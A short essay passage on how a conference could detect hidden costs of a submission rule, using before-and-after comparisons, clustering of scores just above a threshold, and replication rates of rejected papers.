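This kind of harm is easy to miss because the evidence is research that nobody did. A conference could look for it by comparing submissions from before and after it adopts a rule, ideally also checking for the same changes at a similar conference without the rule. Warning signs would include fewer exploratory papers, less variety in methods, and fewer studies of large models by people outside the companies that build them.

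A cluster of scores just above a required minimum could be another kind of warning sign. Suppose a rule requires a score of at least 0.80, and 40 papers report scores between 0.80 and 0.82 while only eight report scores between 0.78 and 0.80. Researchers may be adjusting their analyses until they pass, or the conference may have rejected the papers that fell short. The conference would have to look at all the submissions to tell the difference.

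A conference could also follow up the papers it rejected for breaking a rule. If their findings hold up in later replications about as often as those of accepted papers, the rule is excluding good work without improving what gets published. A rise in compliance with no rise in successful replications would also count against the rule, though a small conference might need several years of papers to detect either pattern. The organisers should decide in advance which results would make them suspend the rule. They should also start collecting the figures before it takes effect, so that they have a baseline.
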